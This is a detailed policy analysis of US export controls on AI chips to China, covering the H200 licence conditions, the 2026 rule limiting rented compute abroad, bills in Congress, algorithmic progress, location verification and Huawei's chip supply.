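On 8 December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Both chips are far above the 2023 thresholds and still need a licence. But BIS now decides applications case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second.

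The H200 easily meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB a second. BIS seems to have set the limits around the MI325X, which has a bandwidth of 6,000 GB a second and a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent below the maximum. The 2023 thresholds did not limit bandwidth. The new limit covers every kind of memory a chip uses, including the cheaper kind on gaming cards.

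Nvidia had also hoped to sell China the B30A, which is essentially half of its B300, but the US government refused in late 2025. Half of a B300 has a TPP of about 27,000, so the B30A would fail the January test on speed but pass on memory bandwidth.

### The conditions attached to a licence

BIS will consider an application case by case only if the exporter meets several conditions. One is that the total TPP of a product shipped to China may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to US customers since the product first went on sale in the United States. To send 100,000 H200s to China, Nvidia must therefore have shipped at least 200,000 to US customers.

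The cap makes it pointless to design a chip above the thresholds for China alone, as Nvidia did with the H800 under the earlier rules, because a chip with no American customers would have a quota of zero. BIS also says the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce chips for American users. This addresses IFP's objection to the H20, that each one used capacity American buyers needed. BIS says it will check that the condition holds, but the rule relies mainly on Nvidia's own data to show this.

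An independent laboratory in the United States then has to confirm that the chips in each shipment have the speed, memory and links stated in the application. It may test a sample instead of every chip. The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China.

Other conditions concern the buyer:

- **Military use.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or intelligence user, and that no such user will get remote access to them.
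- **Remote customers.** If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended customers from China, Russia and six other countries. The buyer must screen its customers and describe how it does so.
- **Trained models.** A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.

Read literally, the condition on weights would stop a cloud company or its customers from publishing an open-weight model trained on licensed H200s, because anyone could then download it. DeepSeek's R1 reached PLA units through its openly published weights. Once the chips are in China, though, BIS depends largely on the buyer to report what it trains on them and who uses the results.

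The university in Xi'an that bought two H200s in October 2026 had been on the Entity List for 25 years, so no licence under this rule should have covered the purchase. The procurement records don't show whether its supplier had obtained the chips under a licence or smuggled them.

### What H200 sales would add, and what Nvidia sold

An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and about 6.7 times as fast as an H20, but its memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times the H20's. H200 sales therefore add much more to China's capacity for training than to its capacity for generating text. The 400,000 or so H200s that Beijing approved in January 2026 have 2.7 times the combined arithmetic speed of the million H20s Nvidia sold in China in 2024, but only about half the combined memory bandwidth.

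Actual sales are harder to establish. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes the products behind Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Chinese sales in the quarter to October only as "less-advanced chips". They were the licensed Hopper products, in practice the H200 and the H20, and the split between the two makes a large difference:

| If the $2.4 billion was all for | Assumed price | Number of chips | Equivalent in H100s, by 16-bit speed |
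|---|---|---|---|
| H200s | $30,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| H20s | $12,000 | 200,000 | 30,000 |

Most of the chips sold were probably H200s, since Chinese buyers had little reason to choose the H20 once they could get the faster chip. If all 80,000 were H200s and one developer had them in a single cluster, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks, with the chips running at 40% of their rated speed.

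These sales don't fit well with the report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales to China for the quarter. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales earlier, or the estimate may be too high.

In any case, the sales have ended for now, and Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China.

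### A limit on rented computing power

Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced AI chips can rent time on them in other countries. As BIS restricted sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented much of the chips' computing power to Chinese companies.

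BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts such rentals. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in question.

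BIS will consider applications case by case, but the rule does not set out the factors it will weigh, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out. The rule does not apply to computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the company files a report with BIS.

Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- **Linked sites.** Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't divide a large cluster among several buildings to stay below 12 million.
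- **Later changes.** A centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. Centres that did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.
- **Intermediaries.** A centre also provides computing "for" a Chinese company if it rents to a foreign customer that trains models on the company's behalf.
- **Missing information.** The supplier has to find out who the centre's customers are and who owns them. If the centre won't say, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

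The last provision puts a much heavier burden on sellers than the Jetson rules do. A supplier of H100s has to ask where the chips will end up, while a distributor can usually sell a Jetson without knowing.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The new limit does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. This rule would therefore not stop a Chinese company from renting more than 12 million TPP from an American site.

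### What 12 million TPP can do

The limit allows at most 757 H100s, or about 95 servers, at a TPP of about 15,830 per chip. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power without a licence, 26.9 million TPP a year, although its limit applied to purchases and not to rentals.

At 40% of their rated speed, the 757 chips perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second:

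757 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17

Repeating DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, which took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would therefore take 1.1 × 10^7 seconds, or a little over four months. The table gives the times for this and other jobs.

| Job | Amount of computing | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 1.9 × 10^19 operations | About 1 minute |
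| DeepSeek's fine-tuning of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 operations | About 2 hours |
| Turning DeepSeek-V3's base model into R1 | 147,000 chip-hours | 8 days |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 operations | 4 months |
| Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 operations | 4 years |
| A training run at the 10^26 threshold | 10^26 operations | 10.6 years |

The one-minute figure includes only the arithmetic. Loading the model and dividing such a small job among hundreds of chips would take much longer, so a developer would normally rent a single server. Eight H100s would finish the job in less than two hours and use about 1% of the allowance.

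BIS says that the rule prevents the use of chips at a level of computing power "that can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". (The rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules used "AI".) This is right for training the largest current models, but a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, and more than enough to run one. At the rate LMSYS measured on H100s, 757 H100s would generate about 2.1 million tokens a second.

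A developer might also try to rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected operators. Ten such rentals would cut a training run of 10^26 operations to about 13 months, if the developer split the work among the sites as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-1. But Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads, including through digital links. BIS could well argue that sites training the same model fit that description.

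It is also unclear whether several Chinese customers of one data centre share the 12 million or each have their own. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If each customer has a separate allowance, a large data centre could serve dozens of Chinese companies without a licence.

### Whether slower chips count

The licence requirement covers only the chips in entry 3A090, excluding memory sold separately, and the computers that contain them. The H20, the RTX 4090 D and the Jetson Thor are below that entry's thresholds. A supplier can therefore ship any number of H20s to a foreign data centre for Chinese customers without a licence under this rule. BIS can still tell a particular supplier that it needs one, as it did in 2025 for H20 exports to China.

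In a data centre with both kinds of chip, the question is whether the slower ones count towards the 12 million. Suppose that a centre in Malaysia rents 4,000 H20s to a Chinese company and wants to add 200 H100s:

- 4,000 × 2,368 ≈ 9.5 million TPP
- 200 × 15,832 ≈ 3.2 million TPP

If the H20s count, the aggregate TPP is 12.6 million and the H100s need a licence under the new limit. If they don't, it is 3.2 million, well below the limit. National Law Review describes aggregate TPP as "the sum across all the chips in a group", which suggests that the H20s count but doesn't specify which chips belong to the group. Operators of mixed data centres have good reason to ask BIS, which is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

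The answer matters even more for generating text than the TPP figures suggest. About 5,070 H20s add up to 12 million TPP. At the rate Ant Group measured, they would produce 3.6 million tokens a second, about 70% more than the 757 H100s.

The measure also limits some of the newest chips more tightly. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have about the same speed at 16 bits, but the B300 is much faster at 4 bits, and TPP uses the highest result. The allowance therefore covers 333 B200s but only 222 B300s. A developer who trains at 16 bits would get a third less computing power from the B300s.

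### The dispute over smaller rentals

Rentals below 12 million TPP can still be restricted. BIS says that a 2023 rule already requires a licence if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, whatever the centre's size. That rule restricts the export of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS now reads those words as including a centre's main remote customer.

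On that reading, a Chinese start-up can rent a few servers in a large foreign data centre without the supplier needing a licence. If it takes over a small centre with 100 H100s, the supplier does need one, even though the total is only 1.6 million TPP. To rent out 757 H100s to one Chinese company without a licence, an operator would need about the same number for itself or other customers.

BIS says the 2023 rule has always meant this and advises companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past rentals "contestable". BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently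 because it thought it needed a new law.

That history weakens BIS's case for penalising past rentals. It matters less for the new limit, which explicitly covers future rentals, although companies could still challenge BIS's authority to impose it. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the Commerce Department directly require licences for remote access.

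The rules now treat a Chinese company differently depending on where it wants to use the chips and whether it buys or rents them. If it buys H200s for a data centre in China, BIS reviews the application case by case. If it buys them for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS applies a presumption of denial. If it rents more than 12 million TPP from someone else's data centre in Malaysia, BIS again decides case by case.

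### The bills in Congress

Congress is close to writing further controls into law. Its negotiators have agreed to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US military policy. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate banking committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and that he gave it on 3 December 2026. Both chambers still have to pass the full package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

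Support for the bills grew in November, partly because of Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed was already facing allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to keep a similar measure out of the defence bill.

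**The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of "Blackwell-caliber" chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are one generation newer than the H200, and the B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. BIS already presumes that it will refuse a licence for such a chip, so the act would mainly stop the administration from changing that policy. The RTX 5090 D and the Jetson Thor also use Blackwell designs, but they are much slower than the data-centre chips the ban appears to target.

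The version introduced in the House would also give Congress 30 days' notice before the Commerce Department approved certain licences for China. Congress could then block a licence by passing a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto such a resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House has added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, but that as of mid-November the administration had not endorsed any of the three bills.

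The Chip Security Act directs the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or monitor their owners' inventories. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia weakened that argument on 30 November, when it announced its own tracking requirement for some foreign cloud companies.

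**The Match Act** would control sales of chipmaking machines to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies whose companies sell these machines, such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then impose the controls on those companies if necessary. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, could continue this work with US permission. Of the three bills, this one would most limit Huawei's production of AI chips, which performance thresholds on American exports can't restrict.

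## What performance thresholds can and cannot control

The thresholds have little effect on work that fits on one chip or server, but they make work several times more expensive if it needs thousands of chips. The table compares the main cases for a user who can get only chips below the 2023 limits, such as the H20.

| Use | Computing power needed | Chip feature that matters most | Effect of the thresholds |
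|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects from a drone | 2.7 × 10^11 operations a second | Small size, low power use | None |
| Planning a robot's movements on board | One Jetson Thor | Memory bandwidth | None |
| Training a robot to walk | 15 minutes on a gaming card | 32-bit speed | None |
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model | 1.9 × 10^19 operations | Memory size | None |
| Running DeepSeek-R1 for a small staff | Eight H20s | Memory size | None |
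| Turning DeepSeek-V3's base model into R1 | 147,000 H800-hours | Speed and memory bandwidth | One to two and a half months on 512 chips instead of 12 days |
| Serving a large model to many users | Hundreds or thousands of chips | Speed and memory bandwidth | 2.6 to 4 times as many chips |
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 operations | Speed | About three times the hardware cost |
| A training run at the 10^26 threshold | 10^26 operations | Speed | 67,000 chips for ten months instead of 10,000 |

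### The argument against thresholds

The argument against relying on thresholds is that many harmful uses of AI need little computing power and that permitted chips provide enough for them. If both claims are true, thresholds do not protect against those uses.

Military offices that run R1 and drones that pick out fuel tanks both show that harmful uses of AI can be small in scale. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes a similar point about a proposed security processor that would check what AI chips are doing. It argues that a country would have to tamper with many chips to break an agreement on developing models, but only a few to break rules on fine-tuning or deployment, although breaking those rules on a large scale would take more.

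Even fairly large-scale misuse needs few chips. In Ant Group's service, one H20 handled 32 requests at once. At that rate, running a thousand copies of R1 at once would need about 32 chips, worth some $380,000, plus a few more to process the prompts. A hundred thousand copies would need over 3,000 chips, and the supply of chips becomes a serious obstacle only at around that scale.

The table leaves little doubt that permitted chips are good enough for the small uses, so thresholds do not prevent those uses of any model that already exists. They also do not prevent the development of new target-recognition models, because a drone maker can train its own detector on a single gaming card. Pretraining a large language model takes far more chips. Everyone who runs R1 depends on a base model that DeepSeek pretrained on two thousand chips, and thresholds might still delay the next model of that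 kind.

### The case for limiting scale

Defenders of the thresholds reply that the controls were never meant to stop small uses. According to McGuire, the US government restricted the chips to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale, which takes enormous numbers of chips. He estimates that the computing power needed for a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a shortage of chips should matter more each year.

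The military value of such a delay depends on how quickly the PLA adopts civilian models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by April the PLA was asking for servers to run it. If adoption is that fast, delaying a Chinese model by a year would also delay the PLA's use of it by about a year. But the PLA can also use foreign models, as ChatBIT's developers did with Meta's Llama. Delaying Chinese models therefore holds the PLA back only if the delayed models would have been better than the available foreign open-weight ones.

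The thresholds do little to raise the cost of running models at scale, because the H20's low price offsets much of its lower output. The separate licence requirement of April 2025 restricted large-scale inference much more than the TPP limit did.

The thresholds affect training most. How long they delay developers depends on how quickly those developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power.

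### Algorithmic progress

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that rate. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then related capability to training:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability and F is the number of operations used to train it. The factor k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, while k averaged 0.168:

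e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain. The researchers could measure k in only three model families, all versions of Llama, and the results range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long slow chips delay a developer. The H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at 16 bits, and the newer B200 is about 15 times as fast. The table shows the delay when a developer has H20s and its American competitor has the same number of faster chips.

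| | Competitor uses H100s | Competitor uses B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the competitor's current level with the same H20s | 13 months | 18 months |
| Lasting delay if both increase their computing power at the same rate | 7 months | 10 months |

The second row is shorter because the developer gains from more chips as well as better methods. It is based on Ho and colleagues' finding that leading models gain 0.55 units of capability a year from the two combined.

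These figures assume that the Chinese developer learns of every improvement as soon as its competitor does, though companies keep many improvements secret. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested only published methods and data. It found that between 2019 and 2025, pretraining became 12 times as efficient through better data and 3.7 times as efficient through better model designs. If those gains multiply, pretraining became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer would need three years to make up for having H20s instead of H100s. But Patel and Han trained only very small models, with up to 10^19 operations, and did not study reinforcement learning.

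Reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly without more pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) looks at pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly pretrained model predicts text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904. Yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The H20 also trails faster chips by less in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

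Leading models also need less training compute than many outsiders assumed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Anthropic has suggested lowering the training-compute threshold for regulating large developers' models to 10^25 operations. About 6,700 H20s, worth $80 million, could complete a 10^25-operation training run in ten months.

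backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A reply there points out that "most" models leaves room for Anthropic's strongest ones to have used more. McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a Chinese company might get a weaker model from the same number of operations.

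The final training run is only part of developing a model, and McCandlish still considers computing power an important basis for AI research. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Blackwell chips. If they were B200s, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks, leaving the rest of the year for experiments and reinforcement learning. A company with 67,000 H20s would need all of them for ten months to complete the same run. Slow chips also delay the experiments that lead to better methods, so the defenders' case is stronger than the delay to a single run suggests.

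Progress may be speeding up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). If Chinese companies could adopt the same improvements as quickly, slow chips would set them back by fewer months. But the capability gap would stay the same, because in the formula it depends only on k and the ratio of computing power.

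### Chips designed to fit the limit

Each time the US government set a limit, Nvidia had a chip for China just below it within about five months: first the H800, then the H20 and later the RTX 5090 D V2.

A limit can still work even if a chip falls just within it. The H20 is much worse than the H100 for training, whereas the H800 gave up almost no useful performance. A limit works only if it measures a property that matters for the use the government wants to restrict. The uses that matter can change faster than the rules, as they did when reasoning models increased the demand for inference.

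Buyers can also stock up before a new rule takes effect. Plans to control high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before BIS adopted them in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply, according to IFP.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, chip thresholds have almost no effect on who can run or fine-tune it. The thresholds can protect only the lead that unpublished models have over published ones. Inexpensive training on stronger models' outputs, as with s1, narrows that lead further.

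Chip performance thresholds do not stop Chinese users from getting strong models that American companies publish, even if the thresholds slow Chinese developers as intended. Such a model gives a Chinese user the results of a training run that the user could not have afforded on H20s. Caputo expects many more companies to produce leading models if pretraining scale matters less, which would make these releases harder to predict.

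### Adding a limit on memory

The most direct way to control the H20 is to restrict memory as well as speed. IFP proposed that BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with the kinds of high-bandwidth memory that already need a licence when sold separately. IFP's alternative was to add memory bandwidth to the thresholds, which would be easier to adjust later. The first option would not affect gaming cards and robot computers, because they use cheaper kinds of memory.

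The table compares a bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB a second, which the government used in April 2025, with a much lower speed limit for all chips.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s | TPP limit of 1,600 for every chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Restricted | Restricted |
| V100 | 2,000 | 900 GB/s | Permitted | Restricted |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 1,344 GB/s | Permitted | Restricted |
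| RTX 4090 D | 4,700 | 1,008 GB/s | Permitted | Restricted |
| Jetson Thor (T5000) | 4,140 | 273 GB/s | Permitted | Restricted |
| Jetson Thor (T3000) | 1,730 | 273 GB/s | Permitted | Restricted |
| Jetson Orin NX | 630 | 102 GB/s | Permitted | Permitted |

A bandwidth limit would make serving models at scale more expensive without preventing small uses. A chip with bandwidth just under 1,400 GB a second could still read a 70 GB model about 20 times a second, if it had enough memory. It could then produce up to 20 tokens a second for one user, which is faster than most people read. But an operator would need nearly three such chips to match the bandwidth of one H20.

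Publishing the limit would do Nvidia little harm now, because the H20 already needs a licence and the company has stopped shipping it to China. The main benefit would be a clear rule for other chip designers, though they could then design chips to fit it.

### Lowering the speed limit

A TPP limit of 1,600 for every chip would cover both gaming cards in the table and the two Jetson Thors. It would also cover Nvidia's car computer, which uses the Thor chip, and the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with a TPP of about 2,270. Buyers in restricted countries would find it harder to fine-tune models at home and train robots in simulation, at least with new American hardware, but cards already in China would keep working.

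A licence requirement would mainly burden gamers, carmakers and robot companies, whose purchases are mostly harmless. BIS would also have to process licence applications for a mass-market product, which it deliberately avoided doing in 2023.

Even so, the Orin in Russian drones would remain far below the limit, and no workable speed limit can keep target recognition out of a drone. The detector described earlier performs 0.27 trillion 8-bit operations a second, equivalent to a TPP of about 2. A chip that reached only a tenth of its rated speed would need a TPP of about 22 to run it. A limit that low would cover almost every recent phone and would be lower than BIS's lightest entry for slower chips, which starts at 8 trillion operations a second, a TPP of 64 at 8 bits.

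### Counting total computing power

A developer can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, which a limit on total computing power can address but a limit on each chip cannot. The supercomputer rule and the rental limit of November 2026 both restrict total computing power. Enforcing such a limit, however, requires knowing how much computing power a buyer has in total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip controls depend on detecting when a buyer pools weaker chips but provide no way to do so.

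Operators can also divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. If the chips were H20s, each site would total 11.8 million TPP, just under the rental rule's threshold of 12 million. About 14 such sites could complete a run of 10^26 operations in ten months, if the links between them did not slow the work.

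Lowering the limit to prevent developers from splitting a job among clusters would affect many more users. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that experts in their working group considered a job split among ten clusters, which might require a threshold ten times lower. For the rental rule, that would mean 1.2 million TPP, or about 76 H100s. Cloud companies would have to compare usage, payments and identities across many accounts, including those of universities and start-ups. Some experts thought a carefully chosen limit could still spare routine work, which uses far less computing than leading training runs. A limit of 76 H100s would not prevent fine-tuning, since that many chips could do the 100-million-token job in about ten minutes.

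Software classifiers can help identify AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model in data centres that cooperated. No one has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

A tamper-resistant meter on each chip would be more reliable, though chips already sold would not have one. The H100 already counts its operations, but the counters were designed for finding faults, and owners can access them through the chip's own software. Ansari cites one estimate that developing such a meter would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had one.

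### Rules on buyers and checks on location

End-use controls can apply to an Orin as well as an H100, so they can cover both the small uses that thresholds miss and large ones. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that oblige a seller to investigate before shipping. IFP argued that the H20 orders of early 2025 were a red flag because the buyers would have had to build at least 494 separate clusters to keep each one below the supercomputer limit.

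These controls fail when a seller does not know the real buyer. Tang and Tran consider it very difficult to verify how chips are used inside China, because companies can redirect them after import, hide behind shell firms, or do civilian and military work in the same organisation. Costello found that PLA buyers took about a year to adapt, which suggests that the rules delay even buyers who eventually get around them. Stricter enforcement would require more government inspectors and more paperwork from sellers, but it would burden ordinary customers less than a lower performance threshold would.

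Checking where a chip is would make smuggling easier to detect. In the method IFP recommends, a server at a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. However, Scher and Thiergart note that someone who extracted the key could reply from anywhere.

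IFP cites an estimate that software-only location verification would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Early versions can locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but not to determine which side of a border a nearby chip is on. A chip that stops responding is also a useful warning.

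IFP suggests stricter export rules for chips without a location check, so that manufacturers have a reason to add one. The check would help against H100 smuggling but do little about permitted chips. It would show that an H20 sold legally in China was in China, but not who was using it, and a Jetson on a drone could work without responding to the check.

### Chips built only for inference

The United States could instead allow sales of chips that run models well but cannot be combined to train large ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. That connection would be fast enough to carry text in and out, but too slow for the model updates that chips exchange during training.

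Training moves far more data between machines than inference needs to send out. At Ant Group's measured rate, 128 H20s would generate about 91,000 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is less than 0.4 megabytes (MB) a second, so a connection of 1 MB a second would be enough. In training, a full set of 16-bit corrections for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size takes up 1.3 TB, and sending it once over that connection would take more than 15 days. Even the H800's slowed links carry 400 GB a second, 400,000 times as much as that connection.

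On its own, such a group of H20s would need about 16 years to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. It could still fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model in under an hour, and it could generate answers for reinforcement learning elsewhere, because text is small enough to send over the slow connection. The design would restrict pretraining much more than the current thresholds do, but it would allow most of the uses central to the argument against those thresholds. Legitimate customers could no longer produce video or other large outputs over the slow connection.

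Scher and Thiergart think developers could build these groups with only minor changes to existing technology. But inspectors would need physical access to make sure nobody added faster cables, and the Chinese government would have to agree to inspections on its territory. Chips designed to be incapable of training would need less supervision, and Scher and Thiergart list them among the technologies whose development has to start early.

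### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia's main objection to the controls is that they drive Chinese customers to Huawei, and sales have shifted in that direction. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, although the company later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in one quarter. Deng (2026) expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate the market (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*), and analysts suggest that domestic chips will supply 90% of it (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

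Software is also shifting toward Chinese chips. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that the two companies could adapt it to Huawei's chips, but did not give Nvidia or AMD early access. Nvidia warned its investors about this long-term loss of influence.

American controls are only part of the reason. Beijing has barred or delayed imports that Washington allowed, and has reportedly made some approvals conditional on purchases of domestic chips. Tang and Tran conclude that licensing the H200 did not appear to change China's drive to replace American technology. They also warn that any added monitoring gives Chinese buyers another reason to avoid American chips, which is a drawback of location checks and strict customer screening.

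The supply of Chinese chips has grown more slowly than demand. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware expected orders to exceed that. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, plans to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, but it gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than Taiwan's TSMC. Some of Huawei's earlier output is also a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do because, according to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million of the dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US rules.

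McGuire forecast in December 2025 that Huawei would make 500,000 chips of the 950 generation in 2026 in his middle case and a million in his high case. The target of 750,000 lies between the two. Even in the high case, which also includes a million older chips, Huawei would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

High-bandwidth memory is the most serious shortage. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in November that no Chinese memory maker was yet producing it in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source. Chinese chip companies have had to buy it on the grey market at much higher prices. The price of the 950PR chip rose around 30%, from 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September (TechCentral.ie, *Prices of Chinese AI chips soar due to shortage of HBM memory*).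 The 950DT, which Huawei designed for training, will cost over 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000 (China Economic Review, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*, 2026).

A 950PR costs about $12,000 at the same exchange rate, as much as an H20 did. Huawei's published plans list its speed as 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is a TPP of 8,000, more than three times the H20's. Real performance may be lower, but a Chinese company that can get a 950PR has little reason to train models on an American chip just under the limit.

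Critics who say export controls help Huawei are right that limits on American chips give it customers, but separate controls on memory and chipmaking machines restrict how many of them it can supply. If a Chinese manufacturer learned to make high-bandwidth memory in volume and SMIC's yields improved, a threshold on American chips would hold back Chinese developers much less, wherever BIS set it.
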